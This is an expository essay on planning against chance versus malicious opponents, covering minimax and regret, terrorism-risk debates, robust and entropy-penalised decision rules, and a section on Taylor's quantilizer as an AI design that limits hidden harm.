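An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers. The adversary also answers the requests itself, and the algorithm's cost is compared with the adversary's. Ben-David and colleagues distinguish two versions by when the adversary must answer. An adaptive online adversary must answer each request as soon as it makes it, while an adaptive offline adversary can wait until the sequence ends and then answer all the requests at the lowest total cost. Ben-David and colleagues proved that randomising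 does not help against the adaptive offline adversary, because if any randomised algorithm achieves a given ratio, some deterministic algorithm does too.

The proof treats the requests and answers as moves in a game of finite length. Nothing relevant is hidden, because the algorithm sees each request before answering it and the adversary sees all the earlier answers before choosing the next request. Therefore, either the adversary can force the ratio above *c* or the algorithm can always prevent it. A strategy that forced the ratio above *c* would defeat every deterministic algorithm, and so also any random mixture of them. If a randomised algorithm achieves ratio *c*, no such strategy exists, so some deterministic algorithm must be able to keep the ratio within *c*.

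Randomising can still help against the adaptive online adversary, but only by a limited amount. If a randomised algorithm has a competitive ratio of *c* against this adversary, some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of at most *c*². The proof doesn't show how to find that algorithm.

Information can hurt the decision-maker even when both sides receive it. Suppose it rains on half of all nights, and the guard knows that half of the strikes fall on A but not whether rain makes a strike on A more likely. The opponent can choose only probabilities that fit these facts. If it must choose them before anyone sees the weather, the guard can ignore the weather, stay at A and lose 1.5 on average. If it can wait until the rain starts, the overall frequency no longer restricts what happens that night, and the guard can again guarantee nothing better than a loss of 2.25.

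*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes two games against a bookie, who chooses a distribution before an observation in one and after it in the other. An earlier version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014), explains that the chance to learn something can leave a decision-maker worse off, because the bookie learns it too and may make better use of it.

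### Aim

So far the opponent has wanted to maximise harm. Some models use an opponent who maximises regret, the harm beyond the unavoidable minimum. In symbols, the regret of policy *p* in scenario *s* is

*R*(*p*, *s*) = *H*(*p*, *s*) − min over *p*′ of *H*(*p*′, *s*).

Schmöcker and Fonzone credit the principle of minimising the greatest regret to Savage. The competitive ratio has a similar purpose, but it divides by the best achievable cost, whereas regret subtracts it.

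In the guard's original table, regret equals harm because the guard could have avoided all damage in either scenario by standing at the right site. The two differ when some of the harm is unavoidable, as it would be if a flood could strike both sites and do 10 units of damage wherever the guard stood.

| | Strike on A | Strike on B | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Protect B | 9 | 0 | 10 |

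An opponent who maximises harm always picks the flood, since no strike does more than 9. Every policy then has a worst-case harm of 10, so the minimax rule gives the guard no reason to prefer A to B. The flood causes no regret, however, because the guard could not have reduced the damage. An opponent who maximises regret therefore chooses between the two strikes, and the guard should again protect A three nights in four, with a worst-case regret of 2.25.

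A guard who faces the tie can still choose the three-in-four policy without weakening the guarantee, but a small difference in flood damage would break the tie. If the flood did 10 units of damage with the guard at A and 9.5 with the guard at B, the harm-minimising policy would be to stand at B every night. To save half a unit in a flood, the guard would leave A open to a strike that does 9. Minimising regret would still lead the guard to A three nights in four, because the flood could cause a regret of at most half a unit.

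Regret excludes flood damage only while the guard can't reduce it. Suppose the guard could spend the night laying sandbags, which would prevent all flood damage but leave both sites open to a strike. Every scenario would then have some policy that avoids all harm, so regret would again equal harm. The guard should now protect A with probability 9/19, lay sandbags with probability 10/19, and never protect B. Adding an option can therefore change the regret of an existing policy, even though that policy still leads to the same harm.

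The two aims can also lead to different mixtures, as with the traveller's two roads. Taking the fast road when it fails takes 30 minutes longer than the slow road would have, and taking the slow road when it fails takes 20 minutes longer than the fast one. If *p* is the probability of taking the fast road, the worst-case regret is smallest when 30*p* = 20(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/5. A traveller who minimises regret therefore uses the fast road twice as often as one who minimises harm. This lowers the worst-case regret from 16 minutes to 12 but lengthens the worst-case average trip from 36 minutes to 42.

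Few real attackers would try to maximise the defender's regret. An enemy who could flood both sites would probably do it, whether or not the guard could have prevented the damage. The regret-maximising opponent makes more sense as a way to model ignorance, in problems where the decision-maker wants to avoid a choice that turns out much worse than an available alternative.

An opponent may instead want only to break a safety constraint, such as keeping damage within what the owner can survive. The modeller can represent this by replacing each harm with 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't, so that expected harm becomes the probability of a breach. In the guard's original game, if the limit is 5 units, only a strike on an unguarded A is a breach, so the guard can prevent one by always protecting A. If the limit is 2 units, a strike on either unguarded site is a breach. The guard should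 then toss a coin to choose which site to protect, limiting the probability of a breach to one half. Both policies differ from the one that minimises average damage, which protects A three times in four.

Bohacek and colleagues' two attackers also have different goals. The one who picks a single link in advance wants to intercept the packet, so the model doesn't favor short routes unless it adds a penalty for each extra hop. The one who listens at every node wants to delay the packet. If an interception causes almost no delay, the router's best policy is to use only the shortest paths. As that delay grows, the router spreads packets over more of the network.

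Szeto asks how likely the travellers' total cost on the three roads is to stay within a safety limit of 1.2 times its normal level. The cost stays within the limit if only one road is damaged, but not if two are. Three demons who choose at random therefore break the limit unless they all hit the same road, which happens one time in nine. Two demons who coordinate can break it every time. A third could raise the cost further by hitting the remaining road, but an opponent who only wanted to break the limit would gain nothing by doing so.

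## How the best protection differs under malice and under chance

Suppose strikes are random and the guard has a long record of them. The guard should protect A every night if half of the recorded strikes hit A, but B every night, as before, if only one in ten did. The table compares these two plans with the minimax policy of protecting A three nights in four, and its last column adds a malicious attacker.

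| Policy | Random, half on A | Random, one in ten on A | Malicious attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect A | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Always protect B | 4.5 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Protect A three nights in four | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

With the first record, mistaking chance for malice or malice for chance adds 0.75 to the guard's loss. Planning for malice when the strikes are random raises the loss from 1.5 to 2.25, and planning for chance when they are malicious raises it from 2.25 to 3. With the second record, planning for malice adds 1.35 if the strikes are random, but planning for chance adds 6.75 if they are malicious. The second mistake is much worse because a guard who follows the record moves away from the more valuable site.

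A guard who is unsure whether the strikes are malicious or random can calculate how likely random strikes must be for the chance plan to be better. Let *r* be the probability that the strikes are random. With the second record, always protecting B gives an average loss of 0.9*r* + 9(1 − *r*), which is less than 2.25 only if *r* is above 5/6. With the first record, always protecting A is better once *r* is above 1/2.

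Randomising never helps against chance, because a mixed policy's average loss lies between the losses from the two fixed posts. The better post changes when the share of strikes on A passes one quarter, so slightly revising an estimate near that figure can move the guard from one site to the other. The minimax policy stays the same when the estimate changes.

### Concentrating and spreading

Unlike a single guard, money and staff can be divided among several sites. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared the best ways to divide such resources under chance and under malice. They assumed linear effects, meaning that each unit of resource does as much good as the one before. The best plan under chance concentrates resources on the sites where they do the most good on average, while the best plan under malice spreads them to reduce the damage an attacker could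 do at the most vulnerable site.

In one example, two sites are worth 10 and 6, and a defender has six units of protection. Each unit reduces the damage from a strike on its site by one. If strikes are random and hit the site worth 10 with probability 0.3 and the site worth 6 with probability 0.7, a unit prevents 0.3 damage on average at the first site and 0.7 at the second. Because the effects are linear, this is true of every unit, so the defender should put all six at the second site.

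A planner who expects malice considers only the site that would suffer more damage. Putting *u* of the 6 units at the larger site leaves damage of 10 − *u* there and 6 − (6 − *u*) = *u* at the smaller one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *u* = 5.

| Plan | Damage left at larger site | Damage left at smaller site | Average if strikes are random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
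| All six at the smaller site | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Five at the larger, one at the smaller | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| In proportion to value (3.75 and 2.25) | 6.25 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 6.25 |

Planners often allocate resources in proportion to some measure of importance. Golany and colleagues found that this matches neither the best allocation against malice nor the best allocation against chance. In the example, it does not give the best result under either model.

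Spreading protection across sites serves the same purpose as splitting the guard's nights between posts, but it doesn't depend on secrecy. Even an attacker who inspects the five units and the one unit of protection can do no more than 5 units of damage.

The advice to concentrate under chance depends heavily on the effects being linear. In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) assumed diminishing returns instead. In their model, spending *c* million dollars on a city lowers the probability that an attack there succeeds to *e*^(−*λc*), where *λ* measures how effective the spending is. Every extra dollar removes the same share of the remaining expected loss. They applied the model to 47 American urban areas, with a budget of $675 million and estimated property losses ranging from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million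 for Fresno.

With *λ* at 0.01, the best plan against a malicious attacker gives roughly $300 million to New York, $170 million to Chicago, $100 million to San Francisco and about $50 million each to Washington and Los Angeles. Philadelphia gets less than $1 million, and the other cities get nothing. An attack on any of these six cities then has an expected loss of about $21 million, and an attack on any other city has an expected loss no higher than that.

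The plan for random attacks depends on where they fall. If New York and Chicago are equally likely and no other city is ever hit, the planner spends everything on those two and brings the expected loss down to about $7.5 million. But an attacker who sees this will go to San Francisco, where $57 million is unprotected. The malice plan costs about $21 million whichever kind of attacker turns up, so the chance plan is the better bet only if the probability of a random attacker is above

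(57 − 21) / (57 − 7.5) ≈ 0.73,

which is the threshold that Shan and Zhuang report for this case.

If random attacks are equally likely in all 47 areas, the best plan against them is the same as the best plan against a malicious attacker. The next dollar does the most good on average where the remaining loss is greatest, which is also where a malicious attacker would strike. So a planner can have good reason to spread protection even without believing there is an attacker.

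In Shan and Zhuang's main cases, the threshold was never below 0.73. It fell to about 0.58 when they varied the budget, and they acknowledge that it falls below one half in some extreme cases. Their results favour planning for malice even when malice is somewhat less likely than chance. However, the strategic attacker in these comparisons values each city exactly as the government does and never gives up.

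### When the attacker chooses how hard to try

The attackers so far can change their target but not the force of the attack. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose a level of effort after seeing the defence. In their main example, the probability of damage to a single target is

*P* = *a* / [10(*a* + *d* + *c*)],

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* the defender's investment and *c* the security the target had to begin with. The attacker gains *u* from damaging the target and pays one unit for each unit of effort, so the attacker chooses *a* to maximise *uP* − *a*. Writing *s* for *d* + *c* and setting the derivative to zero gives

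*a* = √(*us*/10) − *s*,

or no effort at all if this is negative.

With *u* = 500 and *c* = 1, an undefended target attracts about 6.1 units of effort. As the defender invests more, the attacker at first tries harder to compensate, and effort peaks at 12.5 when the defence reaches 11.5. Beyond that point extra effort is no longer worthwhile, so the attacker cuts back, giving up altogether once the defence reaches 49.

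| Defence | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Probability if effort had stayed at the previous row's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 49 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

A planner who treated the attacker's effort as fixed, like the force of a storm, would overestimate the benefit of the first 11.5 units, expecting them to cut the probability of damage to 3.3 per cent. The planner would then underestimate the benefit of the next 37.5 units, which also discourage the attacker. Zhuang and Bier distinguish these two effects in general. Investment directly lowers the chance of damage at a given level of effort, and it can also raise or lower the effort itself. Whether it mainly raises or lowers effort depends on how much the attacker wants the target. With *c* still at 1, an attacker who gains 25 from the damage never increases effort in response to defence,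 and an investment of 1.5 is enough to stop the attack. An attacker who gains 10 or less does not attack even an undefended target.

This kind of deterrence works only if the attacker can see the defence. If each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, there is no equilibrium in which the defender invests and the attacker stays away, because a defender who expected no attack would not invest. Zhuang and Bier therefore advise defenders in general to advertise their investments. This advice is compatible with the guard's secrecy, because the guard hides only which post is covered tonight.

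The attacker's freedom to choose a target can also be a reason to spend less on defence against attack. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender with a single target invests one unit in protecting it from attack and nothing in protecting it from natural disaster. Zhuang and Bier then add a second target that the attacker wants much more. The attacker puts all the effort into the new target, and the defender now spends 0.4 units protecting the original target only from disaster and 0.5 units protecting the new one only from attack.

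When there are many targets, an attacker can respond to each new defence by moving to an undefended target, whereas a hurricane's path doesn't depend on where defences are built. Zhuang and Bier conclude that hardening targets against terrorism becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, and that the Department of Homeland Security's emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters may have been misplaced. They exempt measures that protect many targets at once, such as intelligence and border security. They present their results as qualitative because the values and probabilities in the model are hard to estimate.

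### The dispute over terrorism risk

The Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, used a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Applied to terrorism, it multiplies three numbers:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences of success.

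Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They regarded the expected consequences as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, and that a judgement about a terrorist does not differ fundamentally in this respect from one about a storm or a machine.

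Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that attackers, unlike storms and machines, can read a risk assessment and respond to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who expects the defender to be ready for the top two, and thinks the bottom two are too unlikely to work, will choose the middle one, so any ranking the experts produce will be wrong. Another attacker, unsure which attack would work, might trust the experts and try the one they rate most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would prove correct.

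These examples show that experts can't treat the probability of attack as a fixed quantity to measure and publish, but some predictions are still possible. In the guard's game, the forecast that a quarter of strikes will fall on A remains consistent after both sides have read it, provided the guard protects A three nights in four. Finding such a forecast requires solving the game, which the three-number formula can't do because it leaves out the attacker's response.

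Brown and Cox also describe a problem that arises even if the assessment stays secret. In their example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides initially believe that attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender had not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily against one attack, reducing its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the death toll of either to 200,000. A standard assessment predicts attack B, because it is more likely to succeed, and recommends preparing heavily for it.

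Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Preparing only for B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Preparing for both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Because the attacker can check B first, A is now a real possibility, even though the defender's information about the two attacks hasn't changed.

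The recommendation therefore depends on what the attacker can learn. The table gives the expected number of deaths. Its last row uses Brown and Cox's assumption that an attacker who finds that both attacks would work chooses A.

| What the attacker can learn first | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
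| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which here means preparing lightly for both and limits deaths to at most 144,000. As in the guard's game, this protection has a drawback, since it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can learn nothing useful.

Brown and Cox draw a less convincing lesson from the last row, which they call the lowest-risk case for the defender because it is the only one where the attacker might decide not to attack. The probability of an attack does fall from 1 to 0.72, but every attack now succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.6 without research to 0.72.

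Historical data can mislead in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, 46 per cent of past type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11 per cent of type B attacks. A defender with these figures would strengthen defences against type A. But the attackers know, and the defender doesn't, that elite teams carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary teams most of the type B attacks.

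| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All teams | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of team succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. If better defences against A push attackers towards B, each team's success rate will therefore roughly double, even though the defender expected it to fall to a quarter.

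In a *Letter to the Editor*, Ezell and Collins (2011) replied that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. They also objected that toy examples don't prove that Brown and Cox's preferred methods would work on problems of realistic size. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

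The examples refute the claim that the formula is a reliable guide to spending, but they don't show how often it goes wrong in practice or whether a rival method would do better. An ordinary probability calculation also produces the 576,000 lives in the example, once it includes the attacker's research. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model such research with decision trees or game trees, but they object to replacing that work with a single expert estimate of the probability of attack.

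The accuracy of such estimates is an empirical question. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that experts' forecasts of political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins point to a military forecasting system with a target of 80 per cent accuracy. In their rejoinder, Brown and Cox quote an evaluation in which crude models came close to that target partly by repeating the previous period's outcome. A model that only repeats the last outcome can score well while missing the start and end of every conflict. None of this tests terrorism estimates directly, but it means that a good overall score is weak evidence that a forecaster can anticipate a new kind of attack.

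### Attackers with aims and costs of their own

Replacing chance with an opponent who maximises harm can introduce new errors. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, calls it unrealistic to assume that attackers value targets exactly as defenders do. Attackers may care about publicity or how difficult an attack is. Bier's examples include the Statue of Liberty and the Sleeping Beauty Castle at Disneyland, which may attract attackers more than the lives and money at stake would suggest.

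In Bier's model, the attacker sees the defences and chooses the site where its value to the attacker times the probability of a successful attack is highest. Suppose a thief would gain 1 unit from an unguarded A and 4 from an unguarded B, while the guard's losses are still 9 and 3. If the guard protects A with probability *x*, the thief expects to gain 1 − *x* from A and 4*x* from B, and so goes to B whenever *x* is above 1/5.

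| Probability of protecting A | Thief's choice | Guard's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 9 |
| 0.1 | A | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | B | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | B | 2.25 |
| 1 | B | 3 |

Protecting B every night is the worst policy in the table when the thief prefers B, because it sends the thief to A. The guard does well by leaving B open just often enough to keep the thief interested in it. Bier found more generally that a site can be too secure, meaning that the defender would gain by making it more vulnerable even if nothing else became safer.

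Protecting A three nights in ten cuts the guard's average loss to 0.9, well below the 2.25 of the minimax policy. But this depends on the guard being right about what the targets are worth to the thief. If A were worth 2 units to the thief instead of 1, the thief would choose A and the average loss would be 6.3. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage would also choose A. If the guard thinks the intruder is either the thief in the table or such an attacker, the three-in-ten policy has a lower average loss than the minimax policy only when the thief is more than 75 per cent likely.

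Defenders can therefore gain a lot from learning what attackers want, but they rarely know it precisely. Bier represents the attacker's values as a probability distribution, and the defender minimises expected loss over it. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* describes a way to obtain such a distribution from intelligence experts. The experts rank possible targets, and the analyst infers from the rankings how much weight the attacker puts on each attribute of a target.

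Attacks also use up attackers' resources. Suppose an attacker gains what the guard loses but has to spend 2.5 units on each strike. If the guard protects A three nights in four, a strike on either site brings in only 2.25 on average, so the attacker doesn't strike and the guard loses nothing. If the guard always protected A, the attacker would strike B, which is worth 3. The minimax guarantee is still correct, but someone who read 2.25 as a forecast of damage would overestimate the danger and might pay for unnecessary protection.

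For Bier, this cost includes everything the attacker gives up by attacking, such as foreign aid, safety from retaliation or the chance to attack someone else. When the cost is low, a small increase makes defence more worthwhile, because a little extra protection can then deter the attacker. When the cost is already high, attacks are so unlikely that the defender can spend less. This is why countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

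The value of protection against an attacker also depends on whose losses the planner counts. Bier considers a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those of more than 100 storeys install it. If attackers then turn to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings are safer but society has gained almost nothing. When each site has a separate owner, each has a reason to shift the danger to the others, and together they spend more than a single defender of all the sites would. Owners can add to this overspending even if they correctly predict a malicious attacker.

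Finally, an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible may wrongly believe that A and B are equally valuable. This attacker strikes whichever site the guard protects less often, so a guard who stands at A on slightly more than half of all nights draws every strike to B and loses only about 1.5. If the attacker learns what A is really worth, the guard loses about 4.5 under the same policy. The guard's schedule may itself reveal A's value, since an attacker who sees one site protected more often can guess that it is worth more. Bier excludes this possibility by assuming that attackers already know the defender's values.

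## Opponents between chance and malice

In the guard's record, one strike in ten fell on A. This is some evidence about the next strike, but the guard may not trust the exact figure. A guard who plans for pure chance treats the figure as certain, while one who plans for malice ignores it. An intermediate model keeps the opponent but limits it to choosing among the probability distributions that the guard still considers possible.

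Call this set of distributions *Q*. The guard looks for the policy that achieves

min over *p* of max over *q* in *Q* of *H*(*p*, *q*).

If *Q* contains a single distribution, the opponent has nothing to choose and the model is one of pure chance. If *Q* contains every distribution, the rule is Wald's minimax rule. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the general rule, under the name maxmin expected utility, from a short list of axioms. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if they judged each action by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Under the most distinctive axiom, a person who is indifferent between two uncertain prospects considers a mixture of them at least as good as either one, because a mixture can hedge.

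The theorem derives *Q* from a person's choices, so a large set may reflect limited evidence or a cautious temperament. The guard cannot use the theorem to decide which distributions to put in *Q*.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with rewards instead of harms. A player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism can reset both probabilities before every round. The second machine guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4 and the first only 0.3, so the player always uses the second. The player should do so even if the first machine has been paying more often, since the mechanism might lower its odds as soon as the player switches.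 A player who replaced the ranges with a single prior could choose either machine, depending on the prior, although a uniform prior would also favour the second.

A guard who believes that strikes are random with probability *r* and malicious otherwise is also using a set of distributions. The chance of a strike on A ranges from 0.1*r* to 0.1*r* + (1 − *r*). The upper end exceeds one quarter when *r* is below 5/6, the same threshold below which the guard should stop standing at B every night.

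### Limiting how far the odds can move

Another way to build the set is to start from a nominal distribution, the guard's best estimate, and limit how much the opponent can raise any probability. Suppose the nominal probabilities are 10 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B, and the opponent can multiply either by at most *k*, as long as they still add up to 1. With *k* = 2, the probability of a strike on A can be up to 20 per cent.

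A guard who always protects B suffers harm only from strikes on A, so the worst average loss is 9 × 0.1*k* = 0.9*k* for *k* up to 10. A guard who protects A three nights in four loses 2.25 on average, whatever the odds that the strike falls on A or B.

| *k* | Highest chance of a strike on A | Worst average loss, always protecting B | Worst average loss, protecting A three nights in four | Value of the game |
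|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.8 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 25% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 100% | 9 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The value stops rising at *k* = 2.5 because the opponent can then reach the least favourable distribution. The best policy changes abruptly at this point, even though the value changes gradually. For any *k* below 2.5, a guard who protects A with probability *x*, up to three quarters, has a worst average loss of 0.9*k* + (3 − 1.2*k*)*x*. This rises with *x*, so the guard should always protect B. Above 2.5, the loss falls with *x* over the same range, so the guard should protect A three nights in four. The guard therefore only needs to judge whether *k* is above or below 2.5.

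Financial risk managers do the same calculation, without mentioning an opponent, when they use conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst part of a distribution, such as the worst 5 per cent of days. To do the most harm, the opponent raises the most harmful scenario to *k* times its nominal probability, then does the same with the next most harmful, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. These scenarios make up the worst 1/*k* of the nominal distribution and the rest get zero probability, so the worst-case harm is the average harm over that worst 1/*k*.

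With *k* = 2 and the guard at B, the tail is the worst half of all nights. It contains the 10 per cent of nights with a strike on A and another 40 per cent with a strike on B. Its average loss is (0.1 × 9 + 0.4 × 0)/0.5 = 1.8, as in the table. Similarly, a firm that minimises its average loss on the worst 5 per cent of days acts as if an opponent could make any day 20 times as likely.

The tail average also has a formula that removes the opponent from the problem. For any threshold *t*, the harm is at most *t* plus whatever exceeds *t*, and the opponent can raise the average excess at most *k*-fold. The worst-case harm is therefore at most

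*t* + *k* × (nominal average of max(*H* − *t*, 0)),

and the bound is exact when *t* is the harm at which the tail begins. A computer can then search for the best policy and the best *t* together, as an ordinary minimisation.

A guard who randomises has to average the damage from each kind of strike over the guard's own draw before taking the tail average. If the guard protects A three nights in four, each kind of strike does 2.25 units of damage on average, so the tail average is 2.25 for every *k*. If the guard instead ranked individual nights by the damage actually done, the worst half would average 3.3, which is correct only for an opponent who can also change the probabilities of the guard's draw.

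Computer scientists call an opponent with this kind of cap a smoothed adversary. Kosoy and Pathak note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) that the cap makes learning round by round against an opponent as easy as learning from random examples.

### Charging the opponent for departures

With a cap of *k* = 2.5, a 25 per cent chance of a strike on A is fully possible and a 26 per cent chance is impossible. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent wanted economic policies that would survive errors in the models behind them, and they used a softer limit. Their opponent can choose any distribution but pays a penalty for departing from the nominal one, *q*₀. The decision-maker picks the policy that minimises

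max over *q* of [*H*(*p*, *q*) − *θD*(*q*, *q*₀)], where *D*(*q*, *q*₀) = Σ *q*(*s*) ln(*q*(*s*)/*q*₀(*s*)).

*D* is the relative entropy, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. *θ* is the penalty for each unit of departure. If *θ* is very high, the opponent stays at the nominal odds, and as *θ* falls towards zero, the opponent becomes fully malicious.

The opponent's best reply has a simple form. It multiplies each nominal probability by *e*^(*H*(*p*,*s*)/*θ*) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the most harmful scenarios gain the most. Substituting this reply turns the penalised maximum into

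*θ* ln Σ *q*₀(*s*)*e*^(*H*(*p*,*s*)/*θ*).

Raising *x* reduces the harm from a strike on A three times as fast as it increases the harm from a strike on B. The guard should therefore adjust *x* until the opponent's tilted odds give A a one-in-four chance of being struck. This gives *x* = 3/4 − (*θ* ln 3)/12, or *x* = 0 when *θ* is above about 8.2.

| Price *θ* | Probability of protecting A | Average loss if the nominal odds are right | Worst-case harm |
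|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 or more | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Near 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Here the guard moves gradually from B to the minimax policy instead of switching at a single point. At *θ* = 4 the penalised maximum is 1.88, so under any true odds *q* the guard's average loss is at most 1.88 + 4*D*(*q*, *q*₀). This guarantee weakens gradually as *D*(*q*, *q*₀) grows.

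The drawback is that *θ* does not correspond to anything the guard can observe, whereas *k* at least refers to how wrong the odds might be. Hansen and Sargent choose *θ* by checking whether anyone could use the available data to distinguish the opponent's resulting distribution from the nominal one. If the two are easy to distinguish, the opponent is too strong.

Neither the cap nor the penalty protects against scenarios that the nominal model leaves out. The cap is *k* times the nominal probability, which is zero for such a scenario, and the relative entropy penalty becomes infinite if the opponent gives the scenario any probability. If a guard bases the nominal model on a record that includes no strike on both sites, neither method protects against one.

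### An opponent who hides the harm

The opponents above control how likely each scenario is but not how much harm it does, whereas another kind of limited opponent chooses the harms. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016), a design for AI systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes, follows from a game against this second kind of opponent.

Suppose software chooses the guard's patrol route. It scores each route by how much ground it covers, but its scores don't account for hidden dangers such as a weak floor. Experienced guards have used 100 routes equally often, and their record shows that hidden dangers caused at most half a unit of harm per night on average. Nobody knows which routes the harm came from. If it all came from one route, that route could do up to 50 units of harm each time someone walks it. Software that always takes the highest-scoring route might choose that one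 every night.

To state this in general, let *γ*(*a*) be the probability that a trusted base policy takes action *a*, and let *C*(*a*) be the hidden harm of that action, which is never negative. The opponent may choose any *C* whose average under the base policy is at most *c*. Against a policy *p*, it does best to put all the hidden harm on the action whose probability *p* has raised by the largest factor. The resulting expected harm is

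*c* × max over *a* of *p*(*a*)/*γ*(*a*).

A designer who wants to keep hidden harm below *kc* must therefore never make an action more than *k* times as likely as it is under the base policy. The designer gets the best score within that limit by raising the top-scoring action to *k* times its base probability, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the procedure the capped opponent used to find the worst tail, except that the designer starts from the best action. The resulting policy is a quantilizer, which draws at random from the best 1/*k* of the base policy. With *k* = 10, the patrol software picks at random among the ten best routes, and hidden dangers cause at most 5 units of harm a night.

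*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation where Taylor worked, states that sampling from the top tenth causes at most ten times the expected harm of following the base policy, and sampling from the top hundredth at most a hundred times. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better on the visible goal. The base policy might consist of the actions a human would be likely to take. If it makes a strategy very unlikely, such as lowering cancer rates by giving people another fatal disease, the quantilizer will also be unlikely to use that strategy, however well it scores.

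The hidden harm can also represent error in the score. If the score overestimates the value of the base policy's actions by at most *c* on average, counting underestimates as zero, then the quantilizer's true result is at most *kc* below its score.

The guarantee depends heavily on the base policy. If ordinary guards already suffer a lot of hidden harm, ten times as much may be intolerable. MIRI reports that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repeated draws cause trouble for the patrol software because, if it draws from the top ten routes every night, a particular pair of routes on successive nights can be 100 times as likely as under the base policy, and a particular three-night sequence 1,000 times as likely. The tenfold bound still holds if each night's hidden harm depends only on that night's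 route, but it can fail for harm that builds up from a combination of routes, such as a floor giving way after three crossings in a row.

### When the opponent chooses after an observation

A guard who plans with a set of distributions can foresee changing the morning's plan after learning something in the afternoon, and know in advance that the change will make things worse. This problem does not arise with a single distribution, because the morning's best plan remains the best after the guard learns more.

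This happens to the guard who knows how often it rains and how often strikes fall on A, but not how the two are connected. In the morning, the guard plans to stand at A whatever the weather. If the guard then updates every distribution in the set on the evening's weather, any odds of a strike on A become possible, so the guard switches to protecting A with probability three quarters and loses 2.25 on average instead of 1.5. The guard makes this switch whether it rains or not, although neither kind of weather is a reason to prefer one site to the other.

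In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern attribute this reversal to confusing their two games against a bookie. The morning plan remains right after the rain starts if the bookie chooses before the observation. If the bookie chooses afterwards, the guard is right to update every distribution and should have planned to do so from the start.

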